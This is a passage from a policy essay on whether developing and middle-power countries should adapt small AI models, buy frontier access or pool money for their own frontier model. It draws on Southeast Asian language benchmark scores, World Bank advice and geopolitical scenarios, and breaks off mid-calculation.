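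With 1,456 chips, France could finish the 30-billion-parameter run in 18 days but would need more than five years for a run of $10^{26}$ operations. A public cluster of that size is ample for training small models, but too slow for a country that wants to compete at the frontier.

*Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, published by the Center for Global Development in November 2026, criticizes that kind of purchase. The think tank warns that public debt is already high across much of the developing world, that governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies, and that they often measure the full budgetary effects poorly. It would rather they improved governance and made it easier for businesses to use AI. The World Bank has a related worry that if governments offer foreign investors too many incentives, such as a tax holiday until 2047 for cloud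 and data-centre firms, the public will take on much of the risk while the firms keep much of the return.

The warning is sound for supercomputers and tax holidays, but it is a weak argument against adapting a model for $12,000. Critics of sovereign AI sometimes treat the two as the same policy.

### Scores in twelve Southeast Asian languages

*DeepSEA*, published by Han and colleagues in October 2026, tests models in 12 languages. It uses existing tests, with professional translations for any of the 12 languages a test lacked. Four of the languages (Filipino, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese) have a lot of digital text. The other eight (Burmese, Cebuano, Ilocano, Javanese, Khmer, Lao, Malay and Sundanese) count as low-resource because they have much less. The tasks are grade-school maths, school science, reading comprehension, summarising and translation from English. Models received no worked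 examples, and in maths and science they had to reason in the language of the question.

Scores in the table are out of 100. "High" is the average for the four languages with more text, and "low" is the average for the other eight.

| Model and year | Maths, English | Maths, high | Maths, low | Science, low | Reading, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash, 2026 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 96.4 | 86.1 | 81.7 |
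| Claude-Sonnet-5, 2026 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 95.4 | 82.6 | 80.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, 2025 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| SEA-LION-v4-27B, 2025 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 83.8 | 71.5 | 74.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B, 2025 | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.6 | 71.5 | 73.9 |
| Sailor-2-20B, 2025 | 92.8 | 87.7 | 77.6 | 34.3 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 93.2 | 78.3 | 36.2 | 49.2 | 37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 87.6 | 67.3 | 38.8 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

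The top three are closed models. SEA-LION and Sailor are open models for the region, and the remaining three are general open-weight models.

Gemma-3-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, is nearly as good as the closed models at school maths in Indonesian or Thai. In the low-resource languages, it gets 16.2% of the problems wrong, compared with 3.6% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. The two smallest models get more than 60% of those problems wrong, though they do well in English. Non-Latin scripts add to the difficulty, and Burmese, Khmer and Lao, which use them, had the lowest scores in reading and summarising. But Gemma-3-27B also scored only 68.8% in maths in Ilocano, which uses the Latin alphabet.

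The comparison between SEA-LION and Gemma is the most useful one for a government considering adapting a model. SEA-LION-v4-27B appears to be Google's Gemma-3-27B with further regional training, since *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on building Southeast Asian models, lists a 27-billion-parameter Gemma among the bases for SEA-LION v4. If so, *DeepSEA* measures what the regional training added, which was almost nothing on these tasks. SEA-LION leads by 0.2 points in low-resource maths, well within the sampling error of nearly a point. It ties in science, leads by half a point in reading and trails by about a point in summarising. *DeepSEA* concludes that regional training "remains a vital strategy", but its scores hardly support that.

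AI Singapore's results for its newer models are much better. On SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, adaptation raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 46.06 to 51.57 and the 120-billion-parameter model's from 49.30 to 63.44. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports especially large gains in Tamil and Burmese. AI Singapore also develops SEA-HELM, so it is evaluating its models on its own tests, but they cover cultural knowledge and instruction following, which *DeepSEA* mostly doesn't.

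The difference is most likely due to the starting models. Gemma may already have been good at these languages, so training on more text improved it little, while Nvidia's models had more room to improve. The amount of text seems to matter less. The larger SEA-LION model gained more than twice as much as the smaller one, though it was trained on only 33.5 billion extra tokens and the smaller one on 150 billion. Part of the gain may also come from the final stage of training, in which a stronger "teacher" model scored the answers of the model being trained. A country that uses this method still needs a stronger model to act as the teacher.

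*DeepSEA* has limits. Google Research made it, and a Google model came first. Its questions are mostly translations from English or science questions that don't depend on place, so they don't test whether a model understands Khmer land law or Javanese forms of politeness. That kind of local knowledge is among the main reasons to build a regional model. School maths is also too easy to separate the best systems, and Gemini-3.7-Flash comes from Google's cheaper, faster line, so the frontier is probably further ahead on harder work than the table suggests.

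OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored only 65.8 in low-resource reading, well below SEA-LION. Han and colleagues traced this to the model paraphrasing answers it was supposed to copy word for word. A civil servant who wanted an answer would have been happy with the paraphrase, so the other scores may also misrepresent how useful the models are in practice.

They also found that models reason and summarise better when they work through English, above all in low-resource languages. A cheap alternative to a national reasoning model might therefore be to translate the question into English, have a strong model reason in English, and translate the answer back. The weak point is translation, where models differ widely. On an error measure for translating into the low-resource languages, where lower is better, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 3.5, SEA-LION 6.0 and Qwen2.5-7B 17.6. A small model built only to translate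 well might be a better use of public money than a general-purpose one.

### Other regions

Even the largest models perform far worse in African languages than in English or French, according to the World Bank, which relies on a study published in 2025. Newer models handle Lao and Ilocano well, so the gap has probably narrowed since then, but it may not have closed for languages such as Hausa.

Dialects cause problems even in widely spoken languages. The World Bank reports that one AI system's score fell from 90% to about 55% when its testers introduced Egyptian Arabic. A model trained on formal newspaper language may fail when people speak to it as they do at home. Training it on recordings of ordinary speech might fix this, but more newspaper text won't.

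A small model can outperform a much larger one on a narrow task. Researchers studying Nigerian Twitter found that a small model trained specifically to flag hate speech did better than a far larger general model. The result doesn't show that a Nigerian model would be better at anything else.

The gains in Tamil are encouraging for India, where tens of millions of people speak it. But they come from a Singaporean project that adapted an American model, so they are better evidence for adapting existing models than for India's decision to have Sarvam train one from scratch.

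The argument from language is weaker in Latin America, because Spanish and Portuguese have an enormous amount of digital text and frontier models already handle both well. The case for Latam-GPT, which nearly 200 professionals from 15 countries built on Meta's Llama 3, therefore depends mainly on regional knowledge, skills and control. Those could still justify the project, but good Spanish alone would add very little.

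### Ninety-five percent of what?

India's IT minister, Vaishnaw, claims that small models can serve 90 to 95% of uses, but accounts of the claim differ. News On AIR's *Future of AI will be shaped by smaller, efficient models* (2026) reports him saying that small models already handle nearly 95% of the world's AI work. The Lokmat Times reports that he said models with 20 to 50 billion parameters can address nearly 95% of use cases. Outlook Business' *IT Minister Vaishnaw Rebuttles IMF's 'Second-Tier' AI Country Remark on India* reports that he said they can handle 95% of the work that generates economic value. In remarks published as *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology*, he says they can serve more than 90% of use cases.

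These are three different claims. The claim about current work is the hardest to believe, because the companies behind the most popular chatbots don't disclose their models' sizes, so nobody outside could do the count. The claim about use cases is plausible but depends on how finely they are divided, since "answering questions" could be one use or many. The claim about economic value is the strongest and would justify the most spending. None of the three seems to be based on a published measurement.

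The difference between uses and value can be large. Suppose small models can handle 95 of every 100 uses, and that each of the remaining five is worth $k$ times as much as an ordinary one. The share of value that small models can reach is then

$$\frac{95}{95 + 5k}$$

This is 95% when $k = 1$ and 50% when $k = 19$. A use worth 19 ordinary ones isn't unusual. For example, finding a flaw in a payment system before a thief does is worth many routine email replies.

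The test scores support the claim only for some people. An Indonesian clerk would lose little by using a good 27-billion-parameter model for everyday tasks, but a Lao speaker would lose a lot. The claim is also weaker for smaller models. According to the World Bank, models in the minister's range of 20 to 50 billion parameters need a server and a local network, so a farmer with only a phone would be limited to the sizes that did worst in *DeepSEA*. Newer small models are surely better than the two from 2024, but they may not have caught up in Khmer.

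India's own plans suggest some doubt that models with 20 to 50 billion parameters are enough for 95% of uses. According to News On AIR, the 12 models India was building in January had between 50 and 120 billion parameters. The extra size would mostly be for the other 5% of uses, or a precaution in case the estimate is wrong.

A modest gap in quality matters most on long tasks. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 96.4% on low-resource maths, and SEA-LION scored 83.8%. If these were their success rates on each step of a ten-step job, and any mistake ruined the job, Gemini would finish about 69% of jobs and SEA-LION 17%. Real agents can check their work and recover from errors, so the true gap could be smaller, but an agent that is bad at a task is often bad at checking it too.

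The most thorough argument on the minister's side is *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), by five computer scientists at Princeton University. It proposes replacing the single giant model with many small specialist models. A general "orchestrator" would split up a question about a new drug, for example, and send the parts to a legal model and a biochemistry model. Only the specialists needed for a question would run, which would save a lot of energy and let much of the work happen on phones. The paper calls these specialists "domain-specific superintelligence", a much narrower idea than the superintelligence that safety researchers worry about.

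Specialist models have good precedents, such as systems that solve olympiad geometry problems by combining a learned model with a formal checker. But geometry has exact rules, unlike most government work. Belova and colleagues accept this, and propose writing down each field's concepts and rules first, then training the specialists on examples generated from them. They also concede that a small model trained on excellent text about a field often still lacks depth of reasoning. Their paper sets out a research programme and contains no count of uses. If the programme succeeds, the minister's figure may prove correct in some fields, but someone would first have to write down the rules of each field, such as Indian agriculture.

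Cyber-defence is the clearest example of a use in the remaining 5%. The World Bank singles it out, along with fraud detection, as work in which an outdated open model is especially risky, because attackers keep getting better. The 95% figure doesn't help a country decide how much to pay for access to the best models, which is a question of strategy.

### The World Bank's "small AI"

The World Bank makes a better case than the minister, partly because it claims less. It recommends "small AI", which it defines by the conditions people live in. The term covers small language models, narrow models that make a single kind of prediction, and large cloud models that people can reach by call or text from a basic phone.

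| Application | Task | Model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuru | Diagnosing crop disease from a photo of a leaf | Small, on a phone, offline | More accurate than agricultural extension officers |
| Cough Against TB, India | Screening for tuberculosis from a cough | Small, on a phone, offline | Flagged nine in ten people who had the disease |
| PROMPTS, Kenya | Answering mothers' questions in Swahili | Small, on its own server | Women learned more and sought care more often |
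| Rori, Ghana | Teaching maths by text message | Large, in the cloud | About a year's extra learning, for some $5 per student |

Rori is the most impressive of these examples and is supported by a randomised trial, but it runs on another developer's large model. Nuru and the cough test aren't language models. Only PROMPTS uses the sort of model that national programmes build, a Swahili adaptation of Meta's Llama. The examples are therefore good evidence for using AI in clinics and schools, but fairly weak evidence for building a national language model.

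The nine-in-ten figure means little without the number of healthy people the app flagged by mistake, since a test that flagged everybody would catch every tuberculosis case. The World Bank's July 2026 blog post *Small AI, Big Bets* adds that the app has screened more than 120,000 people and raised correct diagnoses by up to 16%, though the average increase could be much lower. Careful evaluation is rare in this field. By the World Bank's count, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

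The Bank acknowledges that small models do worst on complex or open-ended tasks and fail more often in conditions their training data didn't cover. A tool that screened for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photos nurses took, because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. The Bank recommends matching the model to the risk, with a much higher standard for diagnosing disease than for an everyday task.

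It also gives a good economic reason for public funding. A useful tool for poor farmers may never repay its developer, because the farmers can't pay what it is worth to them. The same is true of tools for languages whose speakers are poor or few. Governments can help by opening up data, sharing computing power and writing tenders that reward tools for working offline instead of for topping a ranking.

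The World Bank summarises its advice as "adopt, adapt, advance", in that order. Its *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) warns against costly attempts to copy advanced AI before a country has foundations such as reliable electricity and trained staff. The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that developing economies need neither large models nor big data centres to benefit from AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*. They can probably get the benefits without either, but not protection against frontier AI.

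### Adapting open models or starting from nothing

A government that wants AI to fit local conditions has several options, and training a model from scratch is the most expensive. The cheapest is to connect an existing model, unchanged, to a local database that it searches before answering. Buenos Aires did this with Boti, its WhatsApp assistant, to help people through more than 1,300 official procedures. Fine-tuning adjusts some or all of a model's weights using a small set of examples. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which some developers regard as copying. Continued pretraining, the method behind SEA-LION and Latam-GPT, trains an existing model on a large body of new text. *OpenSeal* describes one regional model family whose builders added 500 billion tokens, 400 billion of them in 13 Southeast Asian languages.

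Although Singapore is rich, has a capable team and has said it wants sovereign ability in AI, it has trained only its first SEA-LION models from scratch, in 2023, and has adapted other developers' models since. Chavez records that it built the second generation on Meta's Llama 3 and the third on Google's Gemma 2. It then used Alibaba's Qwen for some of the fourth generation and Nvidia's models for version 4.8.

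Training a model from scratch still has some advantages. The team can design the software that splits text into tokens, and so avoid the fivefold penalty for Tamil and Khmer. It also knows what text the model was trained on, and it learns skills that adapting an existing model doesn't teach. But many gaps don't depend on who trained the base model. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports that its continued pretraining included no dedicated Filipino text, an omission that any country can fix by collecting text.

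A model built at home can still give answers that fit another country. Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test model in 2023 that gave the date of National Day as 1 October, which is China's. Chavez thinks training data from China probably contributed to the mistake. In this case, choosing the data carefully would have done more for Taiwan's sovereignty than owning the model did.

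The main risk of relying on open models is that companies may stop releasing good ones. The share of notable new models with open weights fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025, and Meta, whose Llama models underlie several national projects, launched its recent Muse Spark as a closed model. The World Bank warns that the open models already released could soon be out of date. Singapore has changed supplier three times, which suggests that a competent team can switch when a better base model appears, though a team with less money might not be able to.

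The larger the open model a country can run, the closer it can get to the frontier. In 2022 the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, and by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion had reached that level. A laptop could then do roughly what had needed a data centre two years earlier. If that pace has continued, a country that relies on laptop-sized models is about two years behind, and one that can run the largest open-weight models is much closer. Open models probably trail further in low-resource languages. In *DeepSEA*, Gemma-3-27B trailed Google's closed models from the same year by about 12 points on maths in those languages, but by only four in languages with more text.

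A two-year lag is harmless for most public services. It matters more for safety, because a government that has only used older models may be surprised by what newer ones can do. Officials can avoid this cheaply by paying for a few subscriptions to frontier models, even if they never use those models in a public service.

Adapted models also need their own safety tests. Further training changes the weights that the original developer tested, so the developer's results may no longer hold. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Burmese. The World Bank points out that a model with one task is much easier to evaluate than a general one, which needs broad testing even if it is small. Testers of a cough-screening app only have to check what it gets wrong about coughs, but a general Swahili assistant can also be wrong about subjects such as medicines, elections and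 explosives.

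## Arguments and scenarios about the best strategy

Most governments could afford to adapt a small model and still have money for other things. The dispute over strategy is therefore mostly about how to use the remaining money and what a country's ministers and best engineers should work on.

### The case for small models first

The argument for small models has three premises: a country without a frontier laboratory can't change how dangerous frontier AI is; its people need better clinics, schools and farm advice now; and the gains from AI go mostly to countries that use it well, whoever built it. If all three are true, a country such as Kenya or Bangladesh would be wasting its effort by working on superintelligence risk.

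*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that middle powers have already lost the race to build frontier AI but can still win the race to adopt it in their governments and economies. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) adds that models close to the frontier are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, from health care to shipping. The exceptions are certain military systems in which milliseconds matter.

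Leicht and Ball want countries to adopt imported frontier AI, which is a different policy from building small models at home. One way they expect middle powers to fail is by "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives". Their argument supports Rwanda's health chatbots better than India's 20 national models. They also separate middle powers from the least developed countries, which lack the working bureaucracies and industries that AI is supposed to transform. A clinic without reliable electricity would gain little from either imported or domestic models.

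People need services now. At Rori's price of about $5 per student, $20 million would give four million Ghanaian children extra maths teaching. That is a good reason to spend most of an AI budget on services, but not necessarily all of it, since poor countries also pay to prepare for future emergencies through flood warnings and vaccine stockpiles.

Small countries can reduce their risk from frontier AI, because that risk depends on the damage a disaster does at home as well as the chance that it happens. The claim that they can't is weak because it leaves out the damage. If $p$ is the chance of a disaster and $L$ is the loss at home, the expected loss is $pL$. Kenya can do very little on its own about $p$, but it can do a good deal to reduce $L$, for example by making sure that hospitals can work offline and that banks have a backup for their payment systems.

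Groups of countries may also have some influence on $p$. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) acknowledges that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but argues that together they can keep some choice over the technology. Allies could ask to see the rules that powerful AI in the American government has to follow. Big customers could refuse to buy from laboratories that hide accidents. None of this would be easy, and a laboratory could ignore any one of these countries, but having little influence calls for different policies than having none.

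Cyber-defence is the main exception to putting small models first. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects criminals and hostile states to get AI nearly as good as the best through stolen models, open weights and tricks that defeat safeguards. He says it is uncertain, though, whether better AI will favour attackers or defenders overall.

### Harm from AI built elsewhere

The best-known argument on the other side comes mainly from African researchers. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) describe six ways that AI could harm countries that did not help build it. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They expected such systems between 2029 and 2034. Most of the harms they describe could happen without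 superintelligence or an AI escaping control.

The argument for economic harm starts from the fact that many poorer countries grew by selling cheap labour, first in factories and later in call centres and IT services. AI is likely to take over cognitive work first, so companies in rich countries could bring outsourced office work home and automate it. Better robots could then let them do the same with factory work. The poorer countries' exports would lose value relative to their imports, and the profits from automation would go mostly to the countries that own the AI. With weaker economies, the poorer countries would have less to spend on health and education and even less bargaining power than they have now.

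India would feel the early steps soonest, and its economists already worry about the country's IT firms. A Hindi language model would not stop a London bank from cancelling its contract with a Bangalore firm. But cheap AI could also give a small company in Lagos legal and engineering advice that it could never afford from people. Abungu and colleagues rely mostly on economists' predictions, which aren't enough to determine which effect will be larger.

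The other five harms are deadlier armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation on a new scale, deeper cultural subordination, and AI whose actions conflict with human values, which could in the worst case lead to human extinction. Abungu and colleagues connect the harms to weaknesses that many of these countries already have. Africa, for instance, had around 31 armed conflicts involving states in 2020. As a precedent, they cite Myanmar, where the share of people with internet access rose from under 1% in 2011 to about 44% by 2020. Access brought information and jobs, but foreign-built platforms also spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence.

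A small domestic model would help with only some of these harms. It would directly address cultural subordination and could help moderators spot manipulation in local languages, but it would do almost nothing to prevent extinction. It might even make authoritarian rule worse, because a repressive government could use a model that understands every local language to read people's messages.

A government may not be able to prevent the harms that AI could do. Abungu and colleagues urge everyone who cares about the Global South to use whatever influence they have over the development of highly capable AI, but a sceptic can fairly ask what influence Malawi has. Still, Malawi could start to address several of the harms without OpenAI's cooperation, for example by retraining IT workers, finding new exports and limiting police surveillance.

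### People the systems can't see

Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, think poor people may lose out well before AI can do their jobs. In their scenario, AI decides who gets loans, insurance, supply contracts and public benefits. Such systems favour people they can check, who have stable identities, traceable transactions and measurable output. A street trader who deals in cash has none of these. The paper calls such a person "economically invisible", even if their work is valuable.

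Exclusion can then lead to more exclusion. A trader who is refused a loan sells less, produces fewer records and looks like a worse risk the next time. If each refusal cut recorded sales by a fifth, three refusals would leave the trader with about half the original recorded sales ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

Lechuga López and Lara sketch three futures. In the best, AI makes expert knowledge so cheap that it no longer matters where someone is born. In the worst, rich countries no longer need poor people's labour or markets and bypass them. They think the middle future is most plausible, with today's inequalities deepening gradually while the well-connected elites of poor countries do fine. They take no position on when, or whether, AGI will arrive.

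The result depends on AI controlling most of these decisions and continuing to need formal records. The second assumption is doubtful, because voice systems in local languages could let a trader keep accounts by talking to a phone. India's Bhashini programme could make something close to this possible. This makes the hypothesis a better argument for domestic AI than most of those that supporters of domestic AI use. But visibility also has dangers, because a tax inspector or secret policeman can read the same records as a bank.

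The hypothesis is plausible but has not yet been confirmed. Researchers could test it by checking whether informal traders' share of loans falls at lenders that adopt AI, compared with similar lenders that don't. If it does, changing lending rules would help at least as much as changing language models, because a bank in Lima could exclude poor Peruvians just as easily with a Peruvian model.

### Carnegie's four worlds

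Each argument so far depends on an assumption about how AI will develop. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, October 2026) makes those assumptions explicit. They think a middle power's choices should depend mainly on two unknowns: how fast the frontier advances, and the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the leading systems are than open models and other cheap substitutes.

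Frontier models' advantage over open models can grow even if the time lag between them stays the same. Suppose open models stay six months behind. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as the DeepMind researchers estimated, frontier models would have about three times the effective compute of open ones. If growth sped up to a hundredfold a year, they would have ten times as much. How much more useful the extra compute would make them is uncertain.

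There are four possible worlds, depending on whether progress is fast or slow and whether the premium is large or small. "Chokepoint World" has fast progress and a large premium. Of the other three names, "Transform or Die" best fits fast progress with a small premium, "Tiered Access" slow progress with a large premium, and "Adopt for Advantage" slow progress with a small premium. These definitions let us roughly estimate how a small-model strategy would do in each world.

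| World | What small models yield | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, small premium | Good services for years at low cost | Little, apart from everyday harms |
| Fast progress, small premium | Good services, if the country keeps switching to newer base models | Attackers get powerful AI cheaply too |
| Slow progress, large premium | Routine services, and a fallback if access fails | Hard tasks need imported AI, but there is time to negotiate for it |
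| Fast progress, large premium | A fallback that becomes less useful every year | Access to the best AI, defence against it, and a say in its use |

India's economists seem to have in mind a world where AI progresses slowly and cheap models are nearly as good as expensive ones. A system installed this year would still be good enough in five years. Even in that world, training a model from scratch may be a waste, because good open models are available to adapt.

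If progress is fast but the premium stays small, a country's skill at adapting models becomes more valuable than any model it owns. Singapore's habit of changing suppliers would serve it well. But a small premium benefits everyone, including people who want to break into a power grid. A government that judged its position only by its chatbots would miss this danger until an attack happened.

If AI progress is slow and the premium on frontier AI is large, small models would handle government forms and farming advice, while the government would pay a foreign company for its most important uses, such as fraud detection or drug research. But ministers would have years to strike deals, train staff and find other suppliers.

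Chokepoint World is the bad scenario. In Winter-Levy and colleagues' account, large amounts of computing power keep producing big gains, and laboratories learn to stop others from training cheap copies on their models' answers. American systems pull well ahead of Chinese ones, so the free Chinese models that many national projects could adapt also fall behind. The US government then has the means and a motive to restrict access to American systems, as it briefly did in June 2026. A small domestic model would keep a ministry's services running but wouldn't help the ministry understand or resist what the restricted systems could do.

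The two unknowns are also linked. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that more computing power may produce both rapid progress and an advantage for the leader. Suppose fast progress and a large premium each have a 50% chance. If they were independent, each of the four worlds would have a 25% chance. If they usually occurred together, the chances might be 40% for Chokepoint World, 40% for the slow world with a small premium and 10% for each of the other two. Small models would then most likely be either about right or badly inadequate, so relying on them would be a bigger gamble than if all four worlds were equally likely.

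Informed people disagree about which scenario is most likely. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models keep catching up with the leaders, at least for now. It concludes that countries other than the United States and China can get good enough AI without building frontier models, and that their real choice is between different kinds of controlled dependence. The lag measured so far between open-weight models and the leaders fits this view for ordinary uses in widely spoken languages. Whether the pattern continues depends partly on whether companies keep publishing good models, and they have become less willing to do so.

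Access depends on the size of the premium and also on what AI turns out to be best at, a question raised in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* If AI's main value is military, a great power can keep its systems to itself and lose little. If the main value is economic, the owner has to spread AI through its own economy, and ideally through those of its allies, to get the benefit. A large premium would be much easier for Brazil to live with if AI's value is mainly economic.

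### Moves that work in most worlds

Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend finding a position in the AI supply chain that others can't do without. They think this is valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the dangerous ones. When the right choice is unclear, they advise keeping options open, gathering information and hedging against the worst cases. They also warn against waiting for certainty, since Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Chatham House likewise suggests that a middle power with existing industrial strengths should try to become indispensable in one segment instead of competing in all of them.

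This advice is good for South Korea but much less useful to Rwanda, which makes no memory chips. Even a strong position may give a country less power than it seems to. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but the blogger guywj observes in *The Future's Not Set* that this monopoly has mostly brought the Netherlands more American pressure, because the United States can retaliate over security, finance and trade.

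A country can also make itself useful by hosting data centres. Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a country could offer a laboratory about a gigawatt of data centres within one to two years in return for its businesses getting the same models as American businesses. The laboratory would then have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting that country off. He concedes that the deal would cover only commercial access, not models that the American government restricts for security reasons, so it would be weakest in Chokepoint World. A gigawatt is also more than a third of Kenya's peak electricity demand.

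For most of the Global South, the measures that work in all four scenarios are cheaper and less glamorous. A government can keep a few people testing the newest models to learn which scenario it is in. It can design its systems so that one model can replace another within weeks, and keep manual backups for essential services. It can also buy small models for some jobs and imported models for others. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) draws a similar lesson from India and the UAE: complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but they don't have to depend on the United States or China.

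### If AI automates its own research

In a more pessimistic model of AI geopolitics, nearly everything depends on access to the best AI. The model starts when AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, after which whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest. If a leader and a follower both improve their AI tenfold a year, the ratio between them stays the same. But if the leader's AI speeds the leader up to twentyfold while the follower stays at tenfold, the ratio doubles every year and is 32 times larger after five years.

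The model assumes that no international agreement restrains the race, which can then end in three ways. One superpower could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. People could lose control of the AI, and humanity could go extinct or permanently lose power over its future. Or a superpower that is falling behind could start a major war by attacking the leader's AI programme while it still can. An attack is most likely when rivals can clearly see the leader's progress, because they know that waiting will make things worse.

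Middle powers do badly in all three endings. They lack the resources to compete, and no single one can force a superpower to stop. As American or Chinese companies automate their countries' economies, the superpowers need less from other countries, so middle powers lose diplomatic influence when they most need it.

A middle power could instead join one superpower's side and hope to share in its victory. For that to work, the superpower has to win, keep control of its AI and avoid a catastrophic war. If the chances were, purely for illustration, 60%, 70% and 80%, each given that the earlier conditions held, the bet would succeed about a third of the time:

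$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \approx 0.34$$

Even then, the junior partner would have no defence if the winner later broke its promises. Forethought, a research group, still thinks that helping the United States is the best available plan for allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. It says they should use America's need for help against China to secure continued access to frontier AI and new military technology. In its scenario the United States might end up producing 99% of world output, so the allies' reward would depend heavily on American goodwill. Forethought's advice is aimed at rich democracies with influence over AI, and Ghana has much less to offer than they do.

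The model holds only if self-improvement is fast and its results do not leak. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* says that followers may never catch up if the best models continue to need huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and can also speed up their own development. OpenAI's research figures suggest that automation is well under way but still needs frequent human help. Chip shortages, slow experiments and researchers changing employers could all make the gap grow more slowly than the model implies.

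Others expect countries that are behind in AI to gain leverage over time. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on American strategy, assumes that the United States has only a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads. If so, India's bargaining position improves as it waits, whereas in the automated-research model it gets worse every month. A government that can't tell which is right has some reason to negotiate early, because it would lose little by doing so if its influence turned out to last.

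*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that superintelligence might develop slowly after AGI, which would give states and societies time to adapt. It also warns that the AI race could cause humanity to lose control of AI. So a government could have reason to worry about the race even if it doesn't expect a sudden leap to superintelligence.

A small domestic AI model makes no difference to any of the three endings. The analysis assumes there are no international agreements, so it doesn't show that diplomacy is hopeless. Its bleak results are better read as an argument for seeking an agreement while middle powers still have something the superpowers want.

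### The $500 billion alternative

If the frontier premium is large and the US government is unreliable, the logical response is for other countries to build a frontier model themselves. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written in the week after American restrictions shut down a leading model, estimates that this would cost roughly $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
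|---|---|
| About three million advanced chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Spending to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff, including pay to attract researchers from American laboratories | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
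| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht warns that his numbers could be far off, but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. The number of chips alone would be 600 times that in India's next tender. Reed (2026), who interviewed him in June, reports that he expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would make it around $600 billion now.

He names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited to join at any time. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access in a tier below the members, without full voting rights. India or Brazil might well prefer this to depending on Washington, but they would still depend on Brussels and Ottawa.

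The plan can succeed only if present training methods keep working, the coalition's members stay together while Washington offers each of them a better deal, and the United States keeps selling chips to a competitor. To protect its chip supply, the coalition would threaten to withhold the machines and materials that American chip makers need. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet, and the ASML case suggests he is right.

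In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) disputes the premise that frontier models are central to all economic value. She thinks Leicht's preferred alternative, closer integration between European industry and American laboratories, would lead to further capture. If she is right about the value of frontier models, most of the $500 billion would be wasted. Caffarra and Leicht both consider dependence on American laboratories dangerous, but they disagree about whether Europe can do without those laboratories' products.

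A cheaper version would be to build a shared model that stays slightly behind the frontier. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes an open model one or two steps behind, to keep the market competitive rather than to win. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is more ambitious. It proposes that countries pool data and early training and bet on promising research that doesn't require matching the leaders' scale, in the hope of reaching the frontier and perhaps overtaking it. It also tries to make caution a selling point, because banks and hospitals want AI that is reliable and under their control.

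Leicht objects to building a model that stays behind the frontier. If the best AI is vital and other countries can't access it, he argues, a weaker model doesn't help. If they can access it, importing it costs far less than building their own. But this only shows that such a model can't deliver full sovereignty. He concedes that it would weaken American companies' bargaining power a little and let users train it further on private data. The same defence applies to small national models, which are much further behind but cost perhaps a ten-thousandth as much as the moonshot.

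guywj proposes that the same countries pool their supply-chain positions and bargain for access before anyone spends $500 billion. If the coalition fell apart, they would learn that the larger project was hopeless too before paying for it. This seems sensible, since both plans need the same political unity and the larger one also needs three million chips.

A government worried mainly about loss of control has another reason to be wary of the moonshot, because a new frontier laboratory would add a competitor to the race. Leicht proposes that senior officials from each country keep the project in line with public policy, including on safety. That might make it more careful than its rivals, but the laboratory would still be under pressure to keep up with them.

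He writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen." For the Global South, his figure is mainly useful for showing that no national programme there comes close to buying independence from frontier AI, so these programmes need to be justified in other ways.

### When preparedness pays for itself

Preparedness is far cheaper than the moonshot, and a simple sum shows when it is worth buying. Suppose a government spends $20 million on it. Suppose also that frontier AI might cause a loss of $10 billion, for instance by helping criminals disable the payment system, and that good preparation would avoid 5% of that loss. If the disaster happens, the programme saves $500 million. It breaks even when the probability of the loss is

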